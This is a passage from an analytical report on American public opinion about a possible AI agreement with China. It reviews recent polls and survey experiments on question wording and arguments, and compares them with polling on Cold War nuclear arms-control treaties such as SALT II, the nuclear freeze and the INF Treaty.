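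The gap between this 55 percent and the 77 percent who favored an inspection agency is harder to explain. Leaving out the 19 percent who weren't sure would raise the institute's figure to 68 percent (55 / (55 + 26)). The Maryland respondents had also read a full briefing, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Inspections may also make an agreement more attractive by easing the worry that other countries will cheat. The comparison is consistent with that explanation, but the two polls differ in too many other ways for it to be good evidence.

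### Who should be in charge

Two other surveys asked which institutions should oversee or run advanced AI, without describing an agreement. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports more results from the RAND survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025. In that survey, 78 percent rated monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale of importance. RAND then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the American government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

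"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who picked an organization, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues find this striking in a public that wants the United States to lead, and they take it as a sign that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI. But a public-private partnership can be entirely American, so combining the two groups overstates support for international control. A multinational partnership also might not include China.

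The survey's more useful result is about people who worry about China. RAND used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how each attitude is related to people's choices when the others stay the same. For every extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, the odds that someone would choose the American government over "none of the above" were multiplied by

e^0.135 ≈ 1.14

That comes to almost four times the odds at the top of a 0-to-10 scale as at the bottom. People more concerned about China were also more likely to choose private firms, but the coefficient for a multinational partnership was −0.046, which isn't statistically different from zero. People who feared Chinese leadership were more likely to choose American institutions, but about as likely as others to choose a multinational one over none.

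Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may have to ease before the American public will accept non-American institutions, but their estimates only partly support this. Worry about China makes the American government more attractive relative to a partnership, but it doesn't clearly make partnerships themselves less attractive. People who thought monitoring was very important were much more likely to choose the multinational option. If that relationship reflects what people care about, a campaign for an agreement would do better to talk about oversight than about friendship with Beijing.

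The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building AI smarter than humans, asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organizations were among the top choices, along with national regulators and independent scientists, and technology companies came fourth. This is some evidence that the word "international" doesn't put people off. But scientific organizations have a good reputation with many people who would be wary of a treaty between governments, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would view such a treaty.

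In the same survey, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute. This result is relevant to the most demanding kind of agreement, but the published summary gives no details about whether China would join the pause or how anyone would check compliance. Some respondents may have assumed that the whole world would stop, and they might oppose a pause that bound only American companies.

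### Does the sponsor matter?

Most of these polls come from organizations with an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute want tighter control of AI, and America's New Majority Project was looking for arguments that help conservatives. The Maryland group is part of a university and doesn't campaign for AI rules, but its method depends on the idea that citizens can make good policy decisions after a briefing. None of this makes their numbers wrong, and it would be unfair to accept one side's polls and reject the other's.

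It is fairer to judge each poll by the same criteria: whether respondents heard the other side before they answered, whether outsiders can read the exact question, and whether the sponsor published results that hurt its own case.

The AI Policy Institute handled its question about shared standards well. It gave opponents a strong argument, published the wording with a breakdown by party, and reported the result even though it was weaker than almost any other in the poll. Other questions were much easier to agree with. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but respondents saw no argument against one and no mention of a cost. The institute's report puts the off switch on the cover page and mentions international coordination in a paragraph about differences between the parties.

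America's New Majority Project is open about its purpose. Its summary has a section called "How to use this data", which explains that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions. The trust question mentions only the Chinese Communist Party's compliance, so it gave respondents no reason to think about inspections or what China might lose by cheating. The project also reported that half of its respondents still wanted limits on American AI after considering the threat from China. Because this result does not help the project's case, it deserves more weight than results that do.

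The Program for Public Consultation has the fullest safeguards, because people on both sides reviewed its arguments, and it also found the highest support. So the sponsor's views don't predict the result in any simple way. A campaigning group found 55 percent support for shared standards, and a university found 77 percent for standards with inspectors. The amount of explanation in the question and any mention of China as a rival probably matter more than who paid for the poll.

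Even a pollster that isn't campaigning on the issue can get lower figures by making it easier for people to say they have no opinion. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs let people say they didn't know enough about AI to weigh its risks against its benefits, and El Baz and Bach report that 40 percent chose that answer in July 2026. On regulation, 52 percent said there was too little, 16 percent said the amount was about right, 15 percent said there was too much, and 16 percent didn't know enough to say, down from 37 percent a year earlier. If so many people can't yet judge AI itself, a good part of the support for an international AI agency must come from people who formed their opinion while taking the survey.

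### Would Americans trust Beijing to comply?

America's New Majority Project asked about potential international agreements to limit the development of AI. Seventy-four percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with them. The share was 82 percent among Republicans, 75 percent among swing voters and 66 percent among Democrats. Only 4 percent of all respondents had a great deal of trust, so the other 22 percent must have had some trust or no opinion.

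The project's summary is undated, but it refers to a 2022 White House document, and a copy was online by July 2024. The poll was therefore taken at least two years before the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue, and probably when Americans' opinion of China was at or near its lowest. No later national poll seems to have asked about China's compliance with an AI agreement. Distrust may have eased since then, as unfavorable opinion has. But 71 percent of Americans still had little or no confidence in Xi this spring, so it would be surprising if most people now expected Beijing to comply with an AI agreement.

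Naming the Chinese Communist Party probably raised distrust, perhaps by a few points compared with asking about "China" or "the Chinese government." Americans distinguish the party, the part of China they like least, from the Chinese people, whom they mostly like. The wording is still defensible, since the party would in practice decide whether China complied.

Sixteen percent of Generation Z respondents (people born from the late 1990s onward) had a great deal of trust that the party would comply, compared with 4 percent of all respondents. If Generation Z made up about 15 percent of the sample, its members gave more than half of these answers (0.15 × 16 = 2.4 of the 4 percentage points). Younger Americans do think better of China than older Americans do, but careless answers could also produce a figure like this.

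Some respondents who distrusted China still wanted limits on American AI development. Before the project raised the subject of China, 66 percent of respondents wanted limits on rapid AI development in the United States. Since 74 percent expected China to break an agreement, at least 40 percent (66 + 74 − 100) held both views, assuming everyone answered both questions. Support for limits fell to 50 percent after respondents had considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but on the same assumption, at least 24 percent still held both views.

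In the same poll, a plurality of respondents (43 percent) thought that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a bigger risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Among Generation Z, 23 percent thought so. The project's summary places the trust question before the second question about limits. If the interview followed that order, thoughts of Chinese cheating, as well as of China in the lead, may have contributed to the 14-point rise in support for fast development.

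People who distrust a party to an agreement can refuse to sign or insist on checks. Americans clearly favor checks on AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted to make companies meet independent safety standards. In an AI Policy Institute poll that described company-led standards as companies evaluating themselves, voters preferred government-led standards by 62 to 24 percent.

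Americans may not react the same way to China, because their government can fine a company or take it to court but can't do either to Beijing. The most it could do after catching a violation would be to leave the agreement or impose sanctions. Inspectors would be useful mainly for early warning, so that the United States could resume development before it fell far behind. Whether that would satisfy a skeptical voter depends on how quickly inspectors could detect cheating, which specialists can't yet say with confidence.

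The Maryland surveys included an enforcement agency in every international proposal, and the New Majority Project's trust question didn't mention one, so neither can show how much verification affects people's answers. A pollster could measure this by describing the same agreement with China to all respondents and telling a random half that it includes inspections in both countries.

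## Experiments on how wording and arguments move opinion

A poll becomes an experiment when respondents are randomly assigned different versions of a question. The groups should then be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause. Causes are harder to isolate in ordinary polls, because people who give different answers also differ in age, party and much else, and polls with different wordings usually come from different companies in different months.

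In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, AI policy researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to rate either American or Chinese AI research. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports that 46 percent called America's research above average or the best in the world, while 52 percent said the same of China's. Because the assignment was random, the gap can't be due to admirers of Chinese technology choosing to rate China.

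Experiments need large samples, because each version of a question or message goes to only some of the respondents. With 500 people in each of two groups and answers near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is 6.2 points. An experiment of this size can easily miss an effect of three or four points, so a finding of no effect often rules out only a large one. Most experiments also measure opinion minutes after people read a message, and the effect may wear off within a week.

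### The arms race experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's main experiment on China tested whether arguments could change what Americans wanted done about an AI arms race. All the respondents first read that leading analysts saw such a race beginning, with both countries spending billions of dollars on AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. About a quarter of them read nothing more and served as the control group. The others each read one of three short news articles:

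- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The risk article warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

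Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation in the second statement were common safety standards and joint work between research labs.

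On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements. Whether someone wanted to cooperate with China was almost unrelated to whether they wanted to build up military AI (the correlation was −0.05). Later polls found the same mixture of attitudes on trade and diplomacy.

The articles mostly made no detectable difference. The exception was the risk article, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to Zhang and Dafoe. That figure seems to describe the drop in the average rating, not the share of people who changed sides. The article didn't clearly raise support for cooperating with China.

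There are reasons not to build much on this one effect. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level would still be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

The common humanity article also warned of catastrophic war and had no clear effect, so the warning alone can't explain the result. Musk may have been more persuasive on this subject, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from the danger. Musk has since become a much more partisan figure, so the same article might now divide readers by party.

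The null results are also less informative than they look. The control group had already read about an arms race with China, so the nationalist article may have added little. The effect might have been larger if the control group had read nothing about China.

*Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the same survey, shows that the risk article also made people slightly more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The correlation was −0.12 among its readers and −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners need to explain the trade-off, since many people don't see that an arms build-up could make cooperation harder. The shift is too small to prove this, but the advice is sensible, because people who want both policies have no reason to give up either unless they learn that the two conflict.

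The survey also asked how likely the United States and China were to be able to cooperate on AI. Each respondent considered three issues drawn at random from a list of five. The average estimate was highest, at 48 percent, for making sure that AI systems share human values, which is close to what the two governments now say they will discuss. It was lowest, at 40 percent, for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties.

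These results are dated. In 2018 Gallup found that 53 percent of Americans still viewed China favorably, few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation, and the idea of an AI race was new to most of them. The cooperation statement is closer to a question about an AI deal with Beijing than those in recent polls, and it mentioned that the U.S. might have to give something up. But it combined safety standards with joint research, so someone who agreed may have been thinking of either. The distinction matters because in 2026 only a tenth of Americans wanted companies to share AI research with China.

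### What newer experiments add

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the arms race experiment. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared Americans' support for the same AI agreement with and without China. The closest recent work measures whether people prefer international rules to national ones.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, with 2,012 respondents in the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Three features varied at random: whether the aim was to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Proposals with a feature that people like are chosen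 more often, so the method shows how much each feature matters to respondents without asking about it directly.

Across the seven countries, people chose a proposal aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than one aimed at innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. Americans strongly preferred safety and preferred rules written by governments, but they showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in each of the other five countries preferred international ones. International rules were therefore least popular in the two countries that would have to make a bilateral deal.

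On average, the word "international" neither won nor lost a proposal much support among Americans, so this result doesn't mean that they oppose international rules. Averages can hide opposing groups. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported a poll in which voters split 51 to 49 on coordinating AI rules with other countries, with six in ten Democrats for it and six in ten Republicans against.

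The result also helps explain why majorities supported shared safety standards in ordinary polls that asked about them alone. Many people who would accept an international agreement may be just as happy with a good national law. If so, they would approve of an AI deal but would not mind if talks failed.

Military AI may be an exception. In the pooled results, the preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing and stronger for AI in warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because the effects of military AI so obviously cross borders. The finding is mildly encouraging for an understanding on keeping humans in charge of weapons. However, the experiment named no partner country and described no inspections, and the pooled result may not hold among Americans.

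People who worry about AI sometimes still support its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, who judged six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. Respondents who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Some people may conclude that if a technology is dangerous, their own army should have it. But fear of AI can't be randomly assigned, so this finding is a correlation and doesn't show whether frightening people about AI would make them more supportive of its military use.

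### Eight questions that look like an experiment

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, which asked likely voters about shared standards, also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The institute presents this as evidence that support persists when the framing changes. Its description of its methods says it used "split-sample experiments", in which random parts of the sample answer different versions of a question.

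The published data don't fit that description. In detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026), seven of the eight questions each have 1,006 or 1,007 respondents, which is the whole sample. The list of results has no note of a smaller group for the eighth question, about a bill to require safety tests, though it has such notes for questions about past votes and party leanings. Evidently the same people answered all eight questions, with no random assignment between them.

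| What the question offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Chose the alternative or opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards, against no regulation | 78 | 82 | 77 | 8 |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71 | 72 | 72 | 13 |
| A focus on safety review, against a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69 | 74 | 62 | 19 |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 68 | 76 | 64 | 20 |
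| Required review, against voluntary review | 65 | 70 | 62 | 22 |
| A formal review that White House officials are considering | 65 | 64 | 66 | 19 |
| Standards led by government, against standards led by companies | 62 | 67 | 61 | 24 |
| Security testing that the federal government already does with companies | 59 | 56 | 65 | 23 |

The 19-point range therefore can't be read as the effect of wording. The questions differ in the proposal, the alternative and the critics' argument, and any of these could move the result. Mandatory standards may have drawn the most support simply because "no regulation" is an unpopular alternative. Six of the eight questions also appear in a row, so someone who has just endorsed safety testing may endorse formal review partly to be consistent. If each person had been randomly assigned a single version, earlier answers could not have influenced later ones.

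The comparison still shows that no single loaded question can have produced the majority for oversight, which won by more than two to one every time. Loaded wording is harder to rule out as the source of support for an international agreement, which the survey tested only once.

Republicans were nine points more supportive than Democrats of the testing that the federal government already does, while Democrats were 12 points more supportive of a review like the one for new drugs. Because the Trump administration is doing the testing, the question about it may have worked as an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other authority that people use to form an opinion. But the policies themselves also differ. To separate the two explanations, a survey would need to describe the same policy to everyone and credit it to Trump for a random half. Trump would presumably have to sign any agreement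 with Beijing, so the size of his effect on support could matter more than the details of the text.

### Whether people insist that the other side cooperate

Supporters of an AI agreement often assume that Americans would restrain their own companies as long as China did the same. The best-known study of whether the public thinks this way is about climate change. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) distinguishes two ways a country can respond to another's conduct. It can respond in kind, cutting its emissions if others cut theirs and raising them if others do, or it can respond in another area, for example by cutting off trade with a heavy polluter.

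Most Americans wanted their country to act on climate change regardless of what other countries did. In a 2009 German Marshall Fund poll, 76 percent said the United States should do as much as it could even if others did less, and 24 percent said it should do only as much as others did. Results were similar when questions named particular countries. In nine surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80 percent of Americans with an opinion wanted to cut emissions whatever other countries did, and 9 percent wanted to cut them only if developing countries such as China and India did too.

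Tingley and Tomz then gave 708 Americans five scenarios, ranging from a large increase to a large cut in the rest of the world's use of fossil fuels. They scored the response people wanted from the United States on a scale from −100 (a large increase) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. It stayed close to 53 if other countries used more.

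Everyone saw all five scenarios in the same order, so this part of the study was not a randomized experiment. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and included about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the broad pattern held in both parties and is consistent with the national polls.

The study randomized only the form of a country's pledge to use less fossil fuel. All respondents read that the country had made the pledge five years earlier and had since used much more. About half read that it had only said it would cut its use, and the rest read that it had signed a treaty. With a treaty, the share who wanted to cut off trade with the country rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who wanted to criticize it publicly rose from 48 to 59 percent. Only 2 or 3 percent in either group wanted the United States to respond by burning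 more fuel. The margin of error on the 14-point trade effect is about seven points, so a signed treaty clearly made people more willing to punish the country.

The treaty effect probably carries over to AI in some form, because people object to a broken promise whatever it was about. If China violated a signed AI agreement, an American president could expect more support for retaliation than if China ignored a verbal understanding like the one Bessent described in November, so Beijing might take a signed agreement more seriously. But the experiment didn't name the country, and in 2026 only about a third of Americans supported large cuts in trade with China when a poll mentioned the cost to consumers.

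The finding that people act regardless of what others do seems much less likely to apply to AI. A country that cuts its emissions alone still slows global warming a little and gets cleaner air, but one that holds back its AI development alone may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't, and many people would see that as making the danger worse. Opinion polls confirm this, since support for limits on AI has tended to fall when a question stressed that China would get ahead. If Beijing secretly broke a limit, the obvious response would be for Washington to resume its own development, and it's hard to imagine that only 3 percent of Americans would want that.

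In the climate experiments, Americans raised their own ambitions when they heard that others were making sacrifices. Future experiments could test whether the same holds for AI. News that China had accepted real limits on its AI companies might increase support for similar limits at home, even among people who would never have agreed to go first.

### What official criticism does to a popular treaty

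Opponents' arguments may weaken majority support for an agreement. In 2017 much of the world adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed country joined, and the American government campaigned against it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested whether the government's arguments would turn the public against the treaty, even though most people liked the idea of disarmament.

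Herzog and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,219 respondents across the country. A control group saw no argument. Three other groups each read one of the government's objections to the treaty, and a fifth saw a group cue, a signal that other people were against it. The figures below come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, in which Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the original analysis and found no errors that undermined it.

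| What respondents saw | Change in support for joining, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 |
| The United States needs the weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| Other people oppose the treaty | −10.4 |
| The treaty would undermine the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

In the control group, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining. If the group had about as many women as men, overall support was about 65 percent. A single message making either of the top two objections would then have cut support to between 45 and 50 percent. Each estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, so we can't say which of the two objections was stronger, and the smallest effect is barely distinguishable from chance.

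The most effective objection also varied by party, with Democrats responding most to the criticism of enforcement and Republicans to the point about security. When Daarstad and colleagues divided the sample by sex, the security argument lowered support by 28 points among women but only about 8 among men. These groups are small, and the researchers decided to compare them after the original study had ended, so a new sample is needed to confirm the difference.

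Respondents turned against the treaty, but none of the messages did much to change their general opposition to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a voter who hears that Chinese compliance with an AI agreement is impossible to check could stop supporting the agreement while remaining just as frightened of AI. High levels of worry about AI therefore don't guarantee that support for a particular agreement would last.

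The two most effective objections would also be the easiest to make against a deal with Beijing. Critics could say that inspectors can't see what a data center is computing, and that the United States needs the best AI to defend itself from China. Many Americans would find both objections more plausible than they were against the nuclear ban, because most already expect China to cheat. The New Majority Project's respondents moved by a similar amount, 16 points, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership in AI, but that poll had no control group.

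Still, public support for an AI agreement with China should withstand counterarguments better than support for the nuclear ban. The ban would have required the United States to disarm while its rivals kept their weapons, whereas a bilateral AI limit would bind the main rival too. Supporters could also answer the complaint about enforcement if the agreement included inspections. And the American government, the most authoritative voice in the debate, opposed the ban but would presumably defend an AI agreement it had signed.

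The experiment also presented only the case against. In a real debate, people would hear both sides. Respondents to the Maryland survey read strong arguments for and against a treaty on autonomous weapons and still favored it by a wide margin. The drop of 17 to 19 points is better taken as what might happen if critics dominated the discussion than as a forecast.

### Whether a tough leader can sell an agreement

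Americans have a saying that "only Nixon could go to China". Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few could accuse him of being soft on it when he visited Beijing in 1972. The idea is that voters judge a peace offer partly by who makes it. They may attribute an offer from a dove, a leader known for favoring conciliation, to the leader's own inclinations, but they are more likely to think the circumstances call for it when it comes from a hawk.

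In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*) found that hawks have an advantage with the public at home when they begin a reconciliation with an enemy. Historical cases can't settle whether this advantage exists, because hawks and doves come to power at different times and face different enemies.

If the effect holds for AI, Trump's record of tariffs and chip controls makes him better placed than most presidents to sign an agreement with Xi. But an experimenter can give an imaginary president any reputation, while voters already have firm opinions about Trump. Some Democrats might reject a deal because it was his, and Republicans who would have attacked the same text from a Democratic president might accept it out of loyalty, reactions that would have little to do with his being a hawk.

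Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face disadvantages in the other country that offset their gains among voters at home. An offer from someone with a record of hostility is easier to dismiss as a trick. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* notes that this research concentrates on leaders who answer to voters, although most international rivalries include at least one leader who doesn't. Xi doesn't need majority support in China to accept an AI agreement, but he would have to believe that Trump meant to keep it.

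A president's reputation on AI might also matter, though none of these experiments tested it. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down and opposes worldwide rules for it. By the logic of the Nixon example, voters would have more reason to think the danger was real if he agreed to a limit than if a president who had always wanted one agreed to the same limit.

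## Arms control with the Soviet Union as a historical test

No AI treaty with China exists, so pollsters have not been able to measure American opinion during a Senate debate over one. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union, another rival that most Americans disliked and expected to cheat. Pollsters asked about arms control for decades, both in general and as particular treaties came up.

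Two researchers collected much of this record. Graham's MIT doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Failure* (1989), reviewed more than 500 surveys. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* tracked ratings of the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1982. The table uses their figures for three episodes. SALT II was a 1979 treaty that capped long-range missiles and bombers. The nuclear freeze was a campaign for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles.

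| | Opinion of the Soviet Union | Would Moscow keep an arms agreement? | Support for arms control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT II, 1979 | 14% favorable, 38% mixed, 49% unfavorable (February) | 26% yes, 64% no (March) | About 70% for an agreement in general, 25% for SALT II itself (October) |
| Freeze, 1982 | 7% favorable, 32% mixed, 61% unfavorable (March) | 17% yes, 66% no (March) | 72% for a freeze, 21% against (May) |
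| INF Treaty, 1987 | 25% favorable, 71% unfavorable (May) | 50% against signing any agreement because Moscow would break it, 45% disagreed (October) | Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5 (May 1988) |

The 1987 rating has no "mixed" group, so it can't be compared with the earlier two. It is within two points of Pew's latest rating of China, although the Soviet question used a ten-step scale. The last entry for the INF Treaty is a Senate vote, which suggests that public opinion was not a major obstacle but doesn't show how many people approved.

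### An agreement in general and SALT II in particular

President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which never voted on it.

Over two years, the pollster Louis Harris repeatedly asked people whether they favored the United States and the Soviet Union "coming to a new SALT arms agreement". Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, reports that between 67 and 80 percent said yes. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner against the treaty, objected in *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II* that Harris was describing arms control in general and not what the treaty would do. Carter's pollster, Patrick Caddell, took the high figures to mean that the public would back SALT II, but opinion analysts at the State Department shared Schlafly's doubt. They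 thought people could support negotiating without supporting this treaty.

NBC News and the Associated Press settled the argument by asking about both in the same five surveys in 1979. According to Graham, support for an agreement to limit nuclear weapons held at around 70 percent. For the treaty, interviewers first asked whether people had heard or read enough to have an opinion, and only those who had were asked for it. The results, in percent, were:

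| 1979 | Favor SALT II | Oppose | Not sure | Had not heard enough | Favor, among those who had heard enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 13 | 6 | 2 | 79 | 62 |
| Late spring | 26 | 7 | 3 | 64 | 72 |
| July | 21 | 17 | 4 | 58 | 50 |
| September | 20 | 23 | 3 | 54 | 43 |
| October | 25 | 26 | 5 | 44 | 45 |

Part of the gap between 70 percent and 25 percent comes from how NBC and the AP asked their questions. The general question did not filter out people who had never heard of SALT, so they could still endorse limits on nuclear weapons. But the filter doesn't explain the whole gap. Across all the pollsters, Graham puts peak support for SALT II at about 40 percent, still some 30 points below the 70 percent who endorsed limits in general.

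The gap in the last column opened after late spring, when people who felt informed still supported the treaty about as much as the whole public supported the idea. By September a plurality of those who felt informed opposed it. The share of all Americans who favored SALT II was almost the same in October as in late spring, but the share with enough information for an opinion grew by 20 points and opposition grew by 19. On balance, then, people who made up their minds during the debate opposed the treaty. Some earlier supporters may also have switched sides and been replaced by new ones, since each survey used a different sample.

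Harris found the same split within a single survey. In October, 86 percent agreed that it was vital for the two countries to reach an agreement limiting nuclear arms, and 58 percent agreed that SALT II did not adequately protect American security, so at least 44 percent agreed with both. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated both figures, but respondents could consistently want an agreement and think this one was bad.

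A March 1979 poll by the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT II, suggests that much of the reluctance was conditional. Only 20 percent supported the treaty, even with reservations, and 9 percent strongly opposed it. The largest group, 42 percent, wanted more protection for the United States before supporting it. That answer was easy to choose because it didn't mention what the United States might have to give up in return, and the Committee had an incentive to offer it. Still, if so many people will settle for waiting for a better deal, a treaty's opponents don't need to persuade them that arms control is wrong.

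### Cheating, Cuba and Afghanistan

Most Americans expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and many wanted an agreement anyway. In Harris's May 1979 survey, 72 percent thought the chances were good that the Russians would find a way of cheating, while 76 percent favored a new SALT agreement. At least 48 percent therefore held both views.

Distrust also changed too little to explain the treaty's loss of support. The share who thought the Russians could be trusted to keep agreements was 26 percent in March 1979 and 21 percent in September. Over roughly the same period, opposition to SALT II rose from 6 to 23 percent. Distrust may have come to matter more to people's answers. It had little bearing on an agreement without specified terms, but senators spent the summer arguing about whether the United States could detect violations of SALT II.

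The government answered that question poorly. Senator John Glenn, a Democrat who considered verification the central issue, asked in November 1977 for a simple table showing how well the United States could monitor each type of weapon. Platt recounts that Glenn got it about eight months later from a mid-level official, without the backing of the president or the military. Glenn eventually opposed the treaty. The public might have accepted reassurance from military leaders. In October 1979, 70 percent agreed that the Senate should ratify the treaty if those leaders said the country had adequate means of monitoring a Soviet buildup.

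Smith attributes the turn against SALT II to the publicity given to Senate opponents and to the uproar over a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The Senate debate fits the timing better. Among people who had heard enough to have an opinion, support fell by 22 points between late spring and July, before the brigade story broke around the start of September. It fell by only another 7 points by September. The brigade was still damaging, and 63 percent told Harris that the Senate should refuse to ratify the treaty unless the troops left.

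Some of the opposition to SALT II came from people who wanted more arms control. The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979) reports that liberal Democrats complained that the treaty let both sides go on building, while its leading Republican opponent said it legalized a new arms race. Platt thinks the administration encouraged such complaints by presenting SALT II as a modest step toward a better treaty. A poll that offers only "favor" and "oppose" groups these critics with people who wanted no treaty with Moscow at all.

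The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan after all this, in December 1979, and the invasion badly damaged its reputation. In Smith's series, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the country rose from 49 percent in February 1979 to 73 percent in January 1980. Carter asked the Senate to put off the treaty, and 71 percent of Americans approved, though only 12 percent thought the delay would be very effective in discouraging further invasions.

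Yet the invasion doesn't seem to have turned more people against SALT II. Gallup asked those who had heard of the treaty whether the Senate should ratify it. In the fall of 1979, 34 percent said yes and 35 percent said no; in March 1980, it was 39 percent yes and 36 percent no. Support stayed about the same even though Americans' opinion of the Soviet Union had fallen very sharply, perhaps because anyone whom Soviet behavior could turn against the treaty already opposed it. People could also want to shelve the treaty in protest and still think it worth having.

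Most Americans also still wanted some agreement. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, Harris found that 64 percent agreed with him that the United States should scrap SALT II and negotiate again. In the same poll, 83 percent called it vital to reach a nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union.

### The freeze, a popular idea without a text

By 1982 Americans rated the Soviet Union lower than in early 1979 and trusted it less, but they supported arms control as much as ever. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll that May, about 72 percent favored a nuclear weapons freeze. Gallup had recently found that more than three-quarters wanted both countries to halve their nuclear arsenals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982).

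Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a collection of documents for students, notes that 30 percent of American voters considered freeze measures on the ballot that year, in ten states and 37 cities and counties. New Jersey's measure, which asked about a "mutual" freeze, passed in every county. TIME counted victories in eight states in November.

These majorities are impressive because the president opposed the freeze. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes how the White House set up a group in 1982 to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion. Reagan also said that the Soviet Union had promoted the movement, a claim that The Christian Science Monitor examined in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. Some people were persuaded, and 39 percent told TIME's pollsters that foreign Communists had duped the freeze's leaders. Official objections cut support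 sharply in the nuclear ban experiment. But voters in 1982 had heard months of such objections, along with the other side's replies, and still approved the freeze in most places where it was on the ballot.

But the measures were nonbinding, and the freeze never became a treaty with definitions and inspection rules for critics to attack. In April 1983 the Roper Organization tested six arguments for an immediate freeze and six against. The most convincing was an argument against it, that the Soviet Union couldn't be trusted to comply, which 40 percent of respondents found very convincing. Only 29 percent said the same of the strongest argument in favor, that a freeze would free up money for domestic programs.

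*The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a Heritage Foundation paper opposing the freeze, argued that the public had consistently rejected any agreement that would leave the United States behind or rely on Moscow to police itself. That is compatible with the election results, since people could vote for a mutual freeze and assume that someone would verify compliance. Smith likewise concluded that Americans strongly supported the goal but insisted on equal and verifiable cuts. Much like the freeze votes, today's polls on AI agreements measure approval of a goal before anyone has had to defend the details.

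### Why the INF Treaty succeeded

Reagan, who had called for scrapping SALT II, signed the INF Treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987. Two months earlier, half of Americans had agreed that the United States should sign no nuclear arms agreement because the Soviets would not keep their end of the bargain. In May 1979, 42 percent had agreed with a similar statement. Distrust of Moscow was therefore at least as great an obstacle in 1987 as it had been for SALT II.

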